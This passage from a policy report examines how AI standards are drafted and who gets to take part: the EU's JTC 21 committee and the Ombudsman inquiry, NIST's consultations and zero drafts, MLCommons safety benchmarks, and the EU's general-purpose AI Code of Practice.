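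The task group also surveyed JTC 21's members in 2025 about the interests they represented, their nationality and gender, how much time they spent on the work, and how well they knew the AI Act and fundamental rights. It then proposed several measures to make the committee more inclusive. JTC 21 circulated the survey results internally in August 2025. A summary was promised in the September newsletter but did not appear in the next issue, in November. The December issue listed the survey's topics but gave no figures. The full results and the proposed measures are on the internal platform, so people outside the committee cannot check what the task group found or recommended.

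### Two counts of the same committee

The only public result of that survey comes from the Commission, and it appears to contradict an earlier count by Corporate Europe Observatory.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness Task Group |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By January 2025 | Questionnaire sent in March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 participants whom its researchers identified | Members who answered the questionnaire |
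| Main result | More than half from companies or consultancies | More than half from civil society, public authorities and academia, or independent |
| Other figures | 16% academia, 9% civil society | None published |

The campaign group's figures appear in the questions printed in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). The Commission did not dispute the overall picture and acknowledged that industry was still the majority, calling this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later it told the Ombudsman that, according to the survey, the four other groups made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

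The committee's membership may have changed between the two counts, but differences in method could produce the same contradiction without any change at all.

Corporate Europe Observatory had no official membership list that showed employers, so it identified members itself. It found 143 people, while the Commission counted more than 200 on the platform. Suppose 80 of the 143 worked for companies or consultancies. If there were 200 members in all, other interests would have a majority only if they made up at least 38 of the 57 people the researchers missed. That is possible, because consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their work on standards and so may be easier to find than civil servants.

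The survey, by contrast, may overstate the share of civil society, because people who care about inclusiveness may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. The Commission's reply does not give the number of respondents, so there is no way to tell how large this effect might be.

The categories differ too. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, because a consultant may be working for a corporate client. The survey apparently had a category for independents, which a self-employed consultant could reasonably choose. If 20 of the 80 people in the example above did so, the corporate share of the same 143 people would fall from 56% to 42%.

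The "more than half" figure also combines groups with very different interests. A ministry official does not speak for job applicants, and an academic may have research funding from a technology company. The survey result would be the same whether civil society made up 5% of the committee or 30%. The campaign group's 9%, or about 13 people, is the only published figure for how many members represent affected communities.

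A list of members with their employers and any clients would answer most of this. It would not show who does the work, since a company's full-time standards specialist would count the same as a volunteer who attends twice a year. The task group asked members how much time they spent, so it could publish the shares by hours worked as well as by number of members.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

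Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission for the missing information. In January 2025 the Commission replied that minutes and lists of participants existed, but that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing them widely. It said anyone interested could register with a national standards body and ask to take part. It added that it was "not responsible for the content" CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it.

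The group had also asked about a plenary meeting held at Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission answered that national bodies take turns as hosts and choose the venue, and that the next plenary was at a university in Bath. The venue is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the standards. A public list of affiliations would have been much more useful for judging the company's role.

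In May 2025 the group formally requested the experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold them. CEN and CENELEC keep JTC 21's documents on their own platform, although at least five Commission officials can log in and read them. The group had already complained to the Ombudsman before the reply arrived.

The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It based these requests on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise the Commission on policy and new laws.

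Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and said that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, which CEN's members normally sell. The court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them, because people should have free access to the law.

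The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility was hard to reconcile with these judgments. She also noted that CEN and CENELEC would make both technical choices and "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. She asked 13 questions and requested internal documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their employers.

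In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission changed its position on responsibility, recognising that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting but maintaining that the standards bodies were responsible for the technical content. It still defended secrecy, arguing that the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not cover drafts or minutes because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

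This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it means that the public can demand the text only when it is too late to change it. The Commission pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. However, the enquiry draft does not show whether a working group considered a stricter rule and dropped it, or whose objection led to the change. This information would help outsiders decide where to spend their limited time.

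The Commission also refused to apply the rules for expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because such a rule would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest. But the complaint mostly asked for disclosure, and the argument is much weaker there because a company's engineer can name their employer and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

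A better argument for some confidentiality is that an engineer may concede a point more readily if a competitor or a journalist cannot quote it later. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal who said what when they use information from outside the official minutes. The argument would justify keeping individual remarks private, but a list of affiliations would not reveal those remarks.

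In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She thought the Commission had clarified how it monitored the work, but that important questions about transparency remained. The court had never decided whether the public interest could also require the release of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open.

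The European Ombudsman closed the case in November without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions for doing so.

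The decision is about the Commission's conduct, not that of CEN and CENELEC, so it is not a ruling that JTC 21 has a fair balance of members. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission. But the complaint led the Commission to accept more responsibility in writing than it had a year earlier, and it made the survey result public.

In its reply, the Commission noted that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act. By the time she decided, it had cited EN 18286, the quality management standard. On the Commission's own reading, that standard is now part of EU law and people are entitled to read it. The minutes of the meetings where experts wrote it are still confidential.

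### Has wide participation caused the delays?

A broader committee produces more comments to resolve, which probably takes more time. JTC 21's draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments in 2025. At ten minutes each, these would take about 217 hours to resolve, or 36 six-hour meeting days.

Yet the number of comments does not explain which drafts were late. The quality management draft received more than 1,100, almost as many, and went through the same working group. That group unanimously agreed on a quality management text for public enquiry on 14 October 2025, but in December it was still reviewing more than 400 requests to reconsider its decisions on the risk management draft. The subject may explain the difference, since many companies already run quality management systems, whereas a standard on risks to fundamental rights has few models to follow.

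The state of the other drafts in December 2025, as ETUC reported it, also suggests other causes.

| Draft | State in December 2025 | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Internal ballot starting | Public enquiry on 23 January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Internal ballot starting | Public enquiry on 11 February 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted | Public enquiry by February 2026 |
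| Cybersecurity | Full redraft after the Commission's review | Comment resolution until the end of January 2026 |
| Datasets | No working draft yet, more contributions needed | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 |
| Bias | No working draft yet | Working draft in late 2025 or early 2026 |

The drafts on datasets and bias were the furthest behind, and had not reached the stage at which a large number of comments could delay them. The working group was asking for more contributions to the datasets draft. The cybersecurity draft had been close to public enquiry in September. The Commission then reviewed it and decided it needed improvements before it could become a harmonised standard, so the drafters started a comprehensive rewrite.

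At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission's representatives said the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission was not neutral, because it had written the request the committee was struggling to fulfil. It was also defending the committee's inclusiveness to the Ombudsman at the time, so it had a reason not to blame wide participation. Still, its explanation fits the drafts on datasets and cybersecurity.

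The figures do not show who sent the 1,300 comments, so most could have come from companies, from civil society, or from national committees that had combined comments from both. Broad groups may also argue for months before they produce a working draft, and the public evidence can't rule this out because the minutes that would show it are confidential.

Whether JTC 21 was late also depends on the comparison. It missed its deadlines, but those were short for a new field. The average European standard takes six years to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission cited JTC 21's first harmonised standard five years and four months after CEN and CENELEC created the committee.

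Outsiders have their own reasons to want the standards finished faster. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies should not have to follow the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were ready. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Until the rules apply, job applicants and patients go without the protection they are supposed to provide. A union that spends six months improving a clause may therefore delay its own members' protection by that long.

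### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards had already taken exceptional measures to speed up the work. In mid-October 2025, they allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and asked it to set up small drafting groups for the six most delayed standards. ETUC reported that these groups would consist of "already active experts". The groups would finish each text and then send it to the full working group for information and final comments.

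If only a few people can write precise technical requirements, a small group makes sense because it lets them work efficiently, without many people reviewing every sentence. But it adds no expertise, and it excludes newcomers by design, including any who have the knowledge the draft lacks. The other committee members also see the text later, when it is harder to change.

Some JTC 21 experts raised concerns about the decisions. In response, the committee's chair prepared an implementation plan with the leaders of the working groups and projects. ETUC wrote in its newsletter that the plan took the concerns into account, but did not specify what the experts objected to or what the plan changed. The effect on outsiders probably varied. ANEC had experts in every working group and could reasonably claim to be active already, while a patient organisation that had just joined a national committee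 could not.

It is hard to tell how much time the measures saved. The working group agreed on the quality management draft on the day the board's meeting began, so the small groups could not have brought that about. The logging draft also missed its new date, entering public enquiry four months later than planned in December. By then it no longer covered transparency and human oversight.

The drive for speed also affected the content of the risk management standard. The draft first included a catalogue of risks as an annex. By September 2025 the working group had decided to make the catalogue a separate document, and it set aside the contributions it had already received so that it could finish the main standard sooner. The group planned to return to the catalogue in 2026.

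A catalogue of risks is one of the easiest places for an outsider to contribute. A disability organisation may not know how to write a requirement for a risk management process, but it can describe how video interview software misjudges an applicant with a speech impairment. If the catalogue lists that risk, developers will come across it rather than having to think of it themselves. The working group had a defensible reason to finish the risk management process first, since the law requires companies to have one, but this mostly disadvantaged the people whose knowledge would have gone into the catalogue.

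### The standards and the regulation in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, the Commission had announced the citation of only one JTC 21 standard for the AI Act, EN 18286. The logging standard was due only about seven months before the first of the postponed duties takes effect. In its February reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it did not plan to write its own "common specifications" in place of the missing standards. It added that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

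The Commission also wants to change the system behind them. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. When it opened a public consultation a year earlier, the European Commission (2025) promised a process that would be faster, more responsive to policy and more inclusive, "especially for SMEs and startups". Speed and inclusiveness were also the main topics of an expert hearing in March 2026, according to the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026). (The EESC is the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and other groups.)

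The proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, aiming to cut the average development time from six years to four. It would also strengthen the duty of European and national standards bodies to involve small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities, and add transparency and accountability requirements, The Brussels Times reported. The duty on national bodies could matter most for outsiders, because those bodies appoint the experts and cast the votes. The proposal would write the court's rulings on free access into law, with public repositories for standards developed under EU law.

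Other parts of the proposal could take work away from committees like JTC 21. The Commission would clarify when it may use common specifications, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, welcomed the plan. Writing for the group in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) said open-source communities would benefit significantly. A trade union might like the plan less, because it would have to learn each new organisation's rules and find people to send there.

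The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to examine the proposal. Regulation 1025/2012 remains in force until they adopt a replacement.

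## How do NIST and volunteer groups gather input without a formal committee?

NIST staff write the agency's frameworks and collect outside knowledge by email, at workshops, in a chat channel and through a consortium of organisations. In MLCommons, a consortium that publishes safety benchmarks, volunteers help build the tests. Both processes are much easier to join than JTC 21. But nobody outside NIST votes on its texts, and the agency does not have to answer each comment.

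### The Risk Management Framework and the consortium

In a law that took effect in January 2021, Congress instructed NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework. The agency asked for written information that July, published a concept paper and two full drafts, and held three public workshops. NIST counted about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations before it published the framework in January 2023. The framework is general, and other groups have since adapted it to particular sectors, such as finance.

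In June 2023, NIST announced a public working group to advise on a companion document for generative AI, and more than 2,500 people joined. The April 2024 draft suggested more than 400 actions for organisations, and the final version in July 2024 suggested just over 200. A group that large could hardly edit the list together, so NIST's staff had to decide what to cut or merge.

The AI Safety Institute Consortium was more selective. NIST announced it in 2023 and brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and changed its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption. The government technology news site FedScoop described the change as part of a wider shift under President Trump. NIST's AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025.

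The new consortium has six task groups. One is working on a zero draft about testing AI systems, and another is preparing templates for documenting them. NIST is also restarting the old consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

Only organisations can join NIST's AI Consortium, according to its *AI Consortium FAQs*. NIST vets each applicant, and successful ones sign a research agreement that names every person who will take part, even informally. Foreign organisations can join, and there is no application deadline.

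The agreement also limits members' public statements about the consortium to one prescribed paragraph. They can repost NIST's announcements, but must send the agency any opinion article for clearance before publishing it. A civil liberties group that thought NIST was ignoring its advice would apparently need NIST's permission to say so publicly.

NIST's membership list of 20 October 2026 has about 190 entries, down from 280. NIST does not explain the fall, but existing members had to sign an amended agreement, and some may not have. The list includes the largest American AI developers, dozens of universities, and several banks and defence companies. Black in AI, Queer in AI, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum are also members, so some affected communities can take part. No trade union is on the list.

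### The zero drafts pilot, step by step

NIST launched its zero drafts pilot in March 2025 in response to requests for AI standards that could be written quickly and draw on many kinds of expertise that standards committees usually lack. Because these goals are hard to meet together, NIST collects opinions before the formal work begins, so that a standards body can start from a nearly complete text.

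The first step is to choose a topic. NIST offered four and asked which mattered most:

- public documentation of datasets and models
- testing and evaluation
- technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks
- shared terms for the parts of an AI system and the people who build it

NIST chose the first two, partly because of the comments and partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. It may return to the others if it extends the pilot.

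NIST then publishes an outline. It took comments on the testing outline until 12 September 2025 and on the documentation outline until 17 October. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) lists its questions in order of importance, so that reviewers with little time can start at the top. It also gives the staff's reasoning in italics or boxes beside the proposed content, so readers can see why the staff left something out. Drafts from standards committees rarely show this.

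The next step is a full public draft. NIST released the one on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. By ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), it was the pilot's first full draft. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, the US member of ISO.)

Commenters could send NIST a marked-up copy, a list of concerns or an ordinary letter. NIST offered a comment template but did not require it. This flexibility suits a charity with a two-page letter much better than a formal comment table does, because NIST's staff do the redrafting. NIST also asked people to disclose any use of AI assistants, because it wanted practical experience that it could not easily get by asking an assistant itself.

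In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz listed four channels for the pilot: email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, a working group of federal agencies, and the consortium. A union or patient group, for example, could host an hour-long session where its members explain their concerns to NIST staff. Consortium members can do this too, and they also have their own task group for the testing draft.

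Finally, NIST submits the finished draft to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the text as a new project and the subcommittee accepts it, the usual rules on comments and votes apply. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) wrote in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* that NIST would then be "just one voice among many", although it expected to contribute heavily.

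When NIST last updated its project page, on 30 July 2026, almost 17 months after the launch, neither draft had reached this step. The agency described the next revision of the documentation draft as "possibly final", and the testing project still had only an outline. The pilot may still save time if it leaves the formal committee with less to argue about, but nobody can test that until a committee takes up a zero draft.

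### What changed between the outline and the draft

Documentation here means a published description of a dataset or model, such as where the data came from, how the developer tested the model and what it is suitable for. Both versions contain templates with broad fields for this information. The table compares the two versions and shows where NIST credited outside comments.

| Subject | September 2025 outline | July 2026 draft | Credit to comments |
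|---|---|---|---|
| Main templates | Organisations "should" provide every field | One required field in each template, most others optional | None |
| Detailed lists of fields | Examples in appendices | "Default profiles" that a document can conform to | "Extensive stakeholder input" |
| Adapting the templates | A brief mention that profiles might help | Rules under which anyone can write a profile | None |
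| Outside evaluation of a model | No separate field | Optional field in the default profile | Only the general credit for the profiles |
| Whole AI systems | Left out, despite "substantial interest" | Still left out | None, but NIST invites suggestions |

The largest change is to the main templates. The outline expected a developer to fill in all eight fields for a model, including training and evaluation, but the draft requires only enough information to identify the model. A company could publish little more than a name and version number and still claim to follow the basic template. The draft is stricter about format, though. If a company publishes information that belongs in a field, it "shall" put it there or refer to it there.

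NIST explains that the main templates have to work everywhere, while the default profiles can be stricter because organisations are free to use a different profile. The default profiles still leave large gaps. If someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to a dataset or a similar one, the developer must include a risk analysis of the dataset. For models, the equivalent analysis is only recommended. Neither the requirement nor the recommendation applies if the developer is the first to discover a harm and has not told anyone.

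Amironesei and Dunietz attribute the fields, requirements and guidance in the default profiles to stakeholder input, but do not identify individual comments or the changes that resulted. They also mention that people wanted concrete examples, but the draft does not yet include completed templates, and they ask reviewers what form the examples should take. According to the foreword, support for standard documentation came "most notably from industry".

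The same draft says companies can increase trust by explaining what input they received on their documentation, how they acted on it and why. NIST did not publish such an account with the draft. Even a short table of the main requests and the agency's decisions would let commenters see whether their input had changed anything.

To see how comments affected NIST's draft, readers have to compare them individually with the new text. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked NIST to use less prescriptive language and remove three items he considered sensitive: the type of algorithm, the model's size and its hyperparameters (settings chosen for training). All three still appear in the July draft, but none is required. Richards also warned that disclosing training data in detail could break licences and invite lawsuits. The draft lets model developers withhold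 details of their training data that they cannot reveal.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, by contrast asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems, which include the software around a model, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. If a hospital buys a chatbot, for instance, a separate filter may stop it from recommending a dangerous dose, and the model's documentation need not mention that filter. NIST replied in the draft's notes that system-level practice was less mature and that there was too little literature to base a standard on.

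The business lobby got much of the flexibility it wanted, and the civil liberties group did not get its main request. This does not prove that NIST favoured business, because two letters are a small sample, other commenters may have asked for the same things, and NIST itself had asked which fields should be required. NIST's reason for leaving out systems is also plausible, and it had given that reason in the outline before either group commented. The consortium's group on documentation templates plans to cover whole systems, and the Center for Democracy & Technology is a consortium member, so it may have another chance there.

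Domain experts may benefit more from the rules on profiles than from any single field in the templates. A profile adapts the templates to a particular use, sector or region, and anyone can write one. It can add fields or make an optional field compulsory, but it cannot weaken the main template. A hospital association could write a profile for diagnostic models that requires incident reports and test results for each type of scanner. The association would not need NIST's approval, but it would need hospitals to demand the profile when they buy software.

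### Security controls and an open Slack channel

NIST has tried a more continuous form of consultation for cybersecurity. Its SP 800-53 catalogue lists security and privacy controls for information systems in general. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI and stresses that they are voluntary.

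The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the replacement of the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST accordingly renamed the project on 20 October, and its page is now NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). Earlier documents keep the old name.

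In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper and opened a Slack channel. Members can discuss the overlays with the NIST researchers leading the project and help draft them. The paper proposed five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

In January 2026 NIST released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. It discussed the outline at a workshop on 14 January and took written comments until 13 February. The outline explains how the staff build an overlay:

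1. They match known attacks on AI systems, and the defences against them, to controls in the catalogue.
2. They identify the controls that an organisation with ordinary security should already have.
3. They adapt the selected controls to the use case.

For example, the catalogue already includes a control that limits each user to the access they need. The overlay extends this limit to models and automated data pipelines with access to the system. The outline's summary table contains 11 controls, and NIST (2026) proposed almost 50 more, including event logging. The staff asked whether any were missing and said people could suggest controls that are not in the catalogue.

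The overlay covers two examples, reduced from four in the concept paper. One predicts when machines will need maintenance, and the other screens job applicants' CVs. The second shows why the topic under discussion matters as much as who may contribute. Because the project is about protecting information and systems from attack, someone in the Slack channel can help stop a hacker from altering a hiring program's scores. But an applicant is more likely to worry that the program scores older people lower even when it works as intended, which would be a matter for a different project.

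The work has been slow, even with open discussion. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target for the first two documents, an overview and the predictive AI overlay, to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. When NIST updated the project page in October, the newest document listed was still the January outline. The agency plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

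A Slack channel has advantages over a comment deadline. A security engineer can ask what a sentence means, get an answer the same day and suggest better wording. Someone who joins late can still contribute. But it favours people who can follow a chat during working hours, and the most frequent posters can easily look like the majority. It also lacks the rows of a formal comment table, which make it obvious when a suggestion has not received a decision.

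### The 2026 listening sessions

In most of these projects NIST waits for people to submit comments, but in early 2026 it also sought out domain experts. CAISI planned online workshops for April on what helps or hinders AI adoption in healthcare, financial services and education. The workshops were part of a wider effort on AI agents, which NIST describes in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. In a keynote prepared for an ANSI summit, Schlenoff noted that no consensus standards for agents existed yet, so early advice could have had an unusually large effect.

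To apply, an organisation had to send its contact details and up to one page on the barriers to adoption it faced, with reference to common uses of AI. ANSI's *Help Shape AI Adoption in Healthcare, Finance, and Education* (2026) gave a deadline of 20 March, but NIST's page later gave 31 March. Places were limited, and according to *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*, NIST considered applications as they arrived and aimed for a "reasonable range of domain stakeholders". It did not publish more precise criteria.

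Applicants need to write only one page, and they supply the kind of knowledge that drafters lack. For example, a hospital's purchasing manager may know that staff abandoned an AI tool because it needed a separate login, which a standards engineer would be unlikely to guess. NIST asked for failures as well as successes, and it particularly wanted applicants who buy, evaluate or install AI systems.

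The invitation was much less suitable for patients, borrowers or pupils. NIST asked organisations to describe barriers to adoption "within your organization", which assumes that the applicant wants to use AI and is having trouble doing so. A parents' association that thought a school should not adopt a certain system at all could have applied, but it would have had to present its objection as a barrier to adoption.

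NIST has not reported any findings on the sessions' page. In its last update, on 9 April 2026, it thanked applicants and said its team was reviewing their submissions, but did not say how many organisations had applied or which it had chosen. NIST had promised that the sessions would "directly inform" its work on adoption, so applicants could reasonably expect at least a list of participants and a short summary.

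### MLCommons and its safety benchmarks

MLCommons lets outsiders do more of the work than NIST does. Its AI Risk & Reliability group collects tests and combines them into benchmarks that measure how often an AI system gives harmful answers. The group also develops a platform to run them and sets rules for its own decisions. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, volunteers need no previous experience or education.

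The group meets online for half an hour every Monday at 9 a.m. Pacific time, which is early evening in Paris and the middle of the night in Tokyo. Half an hour is probably too short to settle a hard question, so much of the work has to happen elsewhere. Four smaller workstreams cover agents, security, the analysis of results, and systems that handle images or sound as well as text.

The group itself decided what counts as a hazard, which is the most important decision in a safety benchmark. "Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons" (Vidgen et al., 2024) describes the first version, which had 13 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The volunteers had tests for only seven and released this version mainly to get feedback. Version 1.0, called AILuminate, followed in December 2024 with 12 categories and tests for all of them. Elections, previously a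 separate category, became part of "specialised advice", which also covers health, law and finance.

Each category has written rules on which answers are acceptable. To grade a chatbot, the benchmark's software sends it thousands of prompts and uses other AI models to judge whether the answers break the rules. The grade depends on how often they do. The people who wrote the rules therefore decided what "safe" means for every company that quotes the grade, without a public enquiry or a vote by country.

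The list also reflects what is practical to test with a written prompt. A prompt can show whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon, but it is poorly suited to detecting a program that ranks CVs unfairly, because a single answer may look harmless and the unfairness appears only across many applicants. None of the 12 categories specifically covers unfair decisions of this kind.

Anyone can propose another category, but a proposal takes a lot of work. Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark has about 24,000 prompts, an average of 2,000 per category. MLCommons keeps half of them secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass. If a teacher wanted the benchmark to cover chatbots that do pupils' homework, someone would have to write rules for acceptable help, produce perhaps 2,000 prompts and check that the software could judge the answers. A volunteer with one free evening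 a week would need many colleagues or money to do this.

Much of the money comes from industry. MLCommons is a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, and their fees help pay for its work. When MLCommons announced the safety group in 2023, Google said it would join other companies in funding the test platform. The group's two chairs are Peter Mattson, an engineer at Google and the president of MLCommons, and Joaquin Vanschoren, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology.

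Google therefore helps to pay for and lead a group whose tests can be run on its own products. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the tests are lenient. Developers' involvement is also useful, because they know how their models fail, and a benchmark without their support might have no platform and few users. The secret prompts also limit how much any company can prepare for the test. MLCommons at least publishes the names of its chairs and workstream leads and the chairs' employers, while JTC 21 does not tell the public whom its experts work for.

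### How much influence easy entry gives

The main advantage of these informal routes is that newcomers can take part much more easily. A nurse who has never read a standard can email NIST about alarms, or join an MLCommons call, without persuading a national standards body to appoint her or learning the difference between "shall" and "should". These routes may well work better than a formal committee for collecting knowledge that drafters lack.

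Gathering input without a formal committee works less well when people disagree about values. If a nurse wants a log of every override and a software company thinks this would be too expensive, NIST's staff decide between them. The staff may decide well, because they have no product to sell and can give weight to a good argument from someone who could never win a vote. But the nurse can't demand a reason for the decision, and no group of countries can block the text if the staff get it wrong.

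NIST also answers to a government whose priorities can change, and what it wants advice on can change quickly as a result, as when the consortium moved from safety towards innovation and adoption. An organisation that had joined to work on safety could sign the new agreement or leave. Elected governments are entitled to set their agencies' priorities, and some members may have preferred the new ones. Still, the usefulness of membership depends on which topics the agency raises.

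Influence in a volunteer group depends on how much work people can do. This is fairer than selling votes, and it rewards people who solve problems. But like formal comments, it favours companies that can pay staff to take part.

The zero drafts give outside groups easy but temporary access to standards writing. Suppose a patient group persuades NIST to make incident reports compulsory for medical models. When the draft reaches the ISO/IEC subcommittee, any participating country can propose changing "shall" back to "should", and having emailed comments to NIST doesn't entitle the patient group to a seat at that meeting. NIST has offered to consider late comments when it prepares its own contributions to the formal work, so the group could ask the agency to defend the clause. Otherwise, the group has to join INCITS/AI or another country's committee, which takes the time and expertise that the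 zero drafts were supposed to spare it.

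## How did the EU draft its code for general-purpose AI with about a thousand participants?

Thirteen unpaid experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between October 2024 and July 2025, drawing on comments from about 1,000 participants. They explained in writing how comments had changed their second draft, an explanation outsiders rarely see in standards work. But participants had no vote on the text, and the drafters held separate meetings with the companies it was meant to regulate.

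The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third applies only to developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

### Getting in

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, accepted applications from 30 July to 25 August 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for different applicants.

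| Applicant | What the applicant had to show |
|---|---|
| Model providers | Existing or planned operations in the EU |
| Companies that build on the models, and industry associations | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest |
| Civil society and rightsholder organisations | Presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and that they represent an affected group |
| Academics and other independent experts | Relevant expertise, from anywhere in the world |

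An American professor could therefore join on the basis of publications, but a Kenyan association of content moderators could not join as a civil society organisation. The AI Office encouraged organisations that represented only themselves to work through a larger one. A job applicant with neither specialist expertise nor an organisation fit no category.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants could choose any of four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on systemic risk. All the meetings were online, which saved travel costs, but the AI Office did not pay anyone for their time.

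### Who held the pen

The AI Office chose five chairs and eight vice-chairs from the academics and independent experts who applied. They could not have a financial interest that might affect their independence. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Participants could send written comments on each draft, and the working groups met to discuss them. At the November meetings, participants could also speak, question the chairs and answer polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs met separately with national representatives and members of the European Parliament. Unlike a standards committee, the chairs did not have to answer each comment, but the AI Office wanted the final code to reflect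 the submissions "as far as possible".

An opening consultation drew 427 submissions. The chairs then received 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, almost four on the second (over Christmas) and less than three on the third.

The drafters were in a hurry too. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft came out three weeks later. If the 13 experts had divided the submissions equally, each would have had 27 to read while also rewriting the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes insiders who said that a group of consultancies helped by reviewing or summarising written comments. This gave the consultants some influence, because a busy drafter may never see a point they leave out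 of a summary.

### Outside testing

The rule on outside testing is the clearest case of comments changing the safety chapter. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model with systemic risk. The chairs listed two open questions in the draft: when such testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it.

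Model providers said there were still few qualified testers. They also feared that the rule on outside testing would in effect make them seek approval before each release, and thought such testing might be unnecessary and onerous. Other participants wanted outside testing to be mandatory. Both sides wanted to know who would count as a qualified assessor.

The chairs described this dispute in a box below the new rule in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and called their revision a "direct response" to it. A company would now need outside assessors in two situations:

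- It could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market.
- It lacked the expertise or information to assess a risk itself.

For example, a company whose new model was much better at virology than any other on sale in Europe would have to bring in outside assessors. If it searched in good faith and found nobody suitable, it could rely on its own staff and explain why in its report to the AI Office. It could also reject an assessor's conclusions if it recorded the disagreement.

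This was closer to what the providers wanted than the first draft was, but they did not get a purely voluntary rule. The final *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) makes independent evaluation before release the norm. The main exceptions are models at least as safe as one already assessed, and companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

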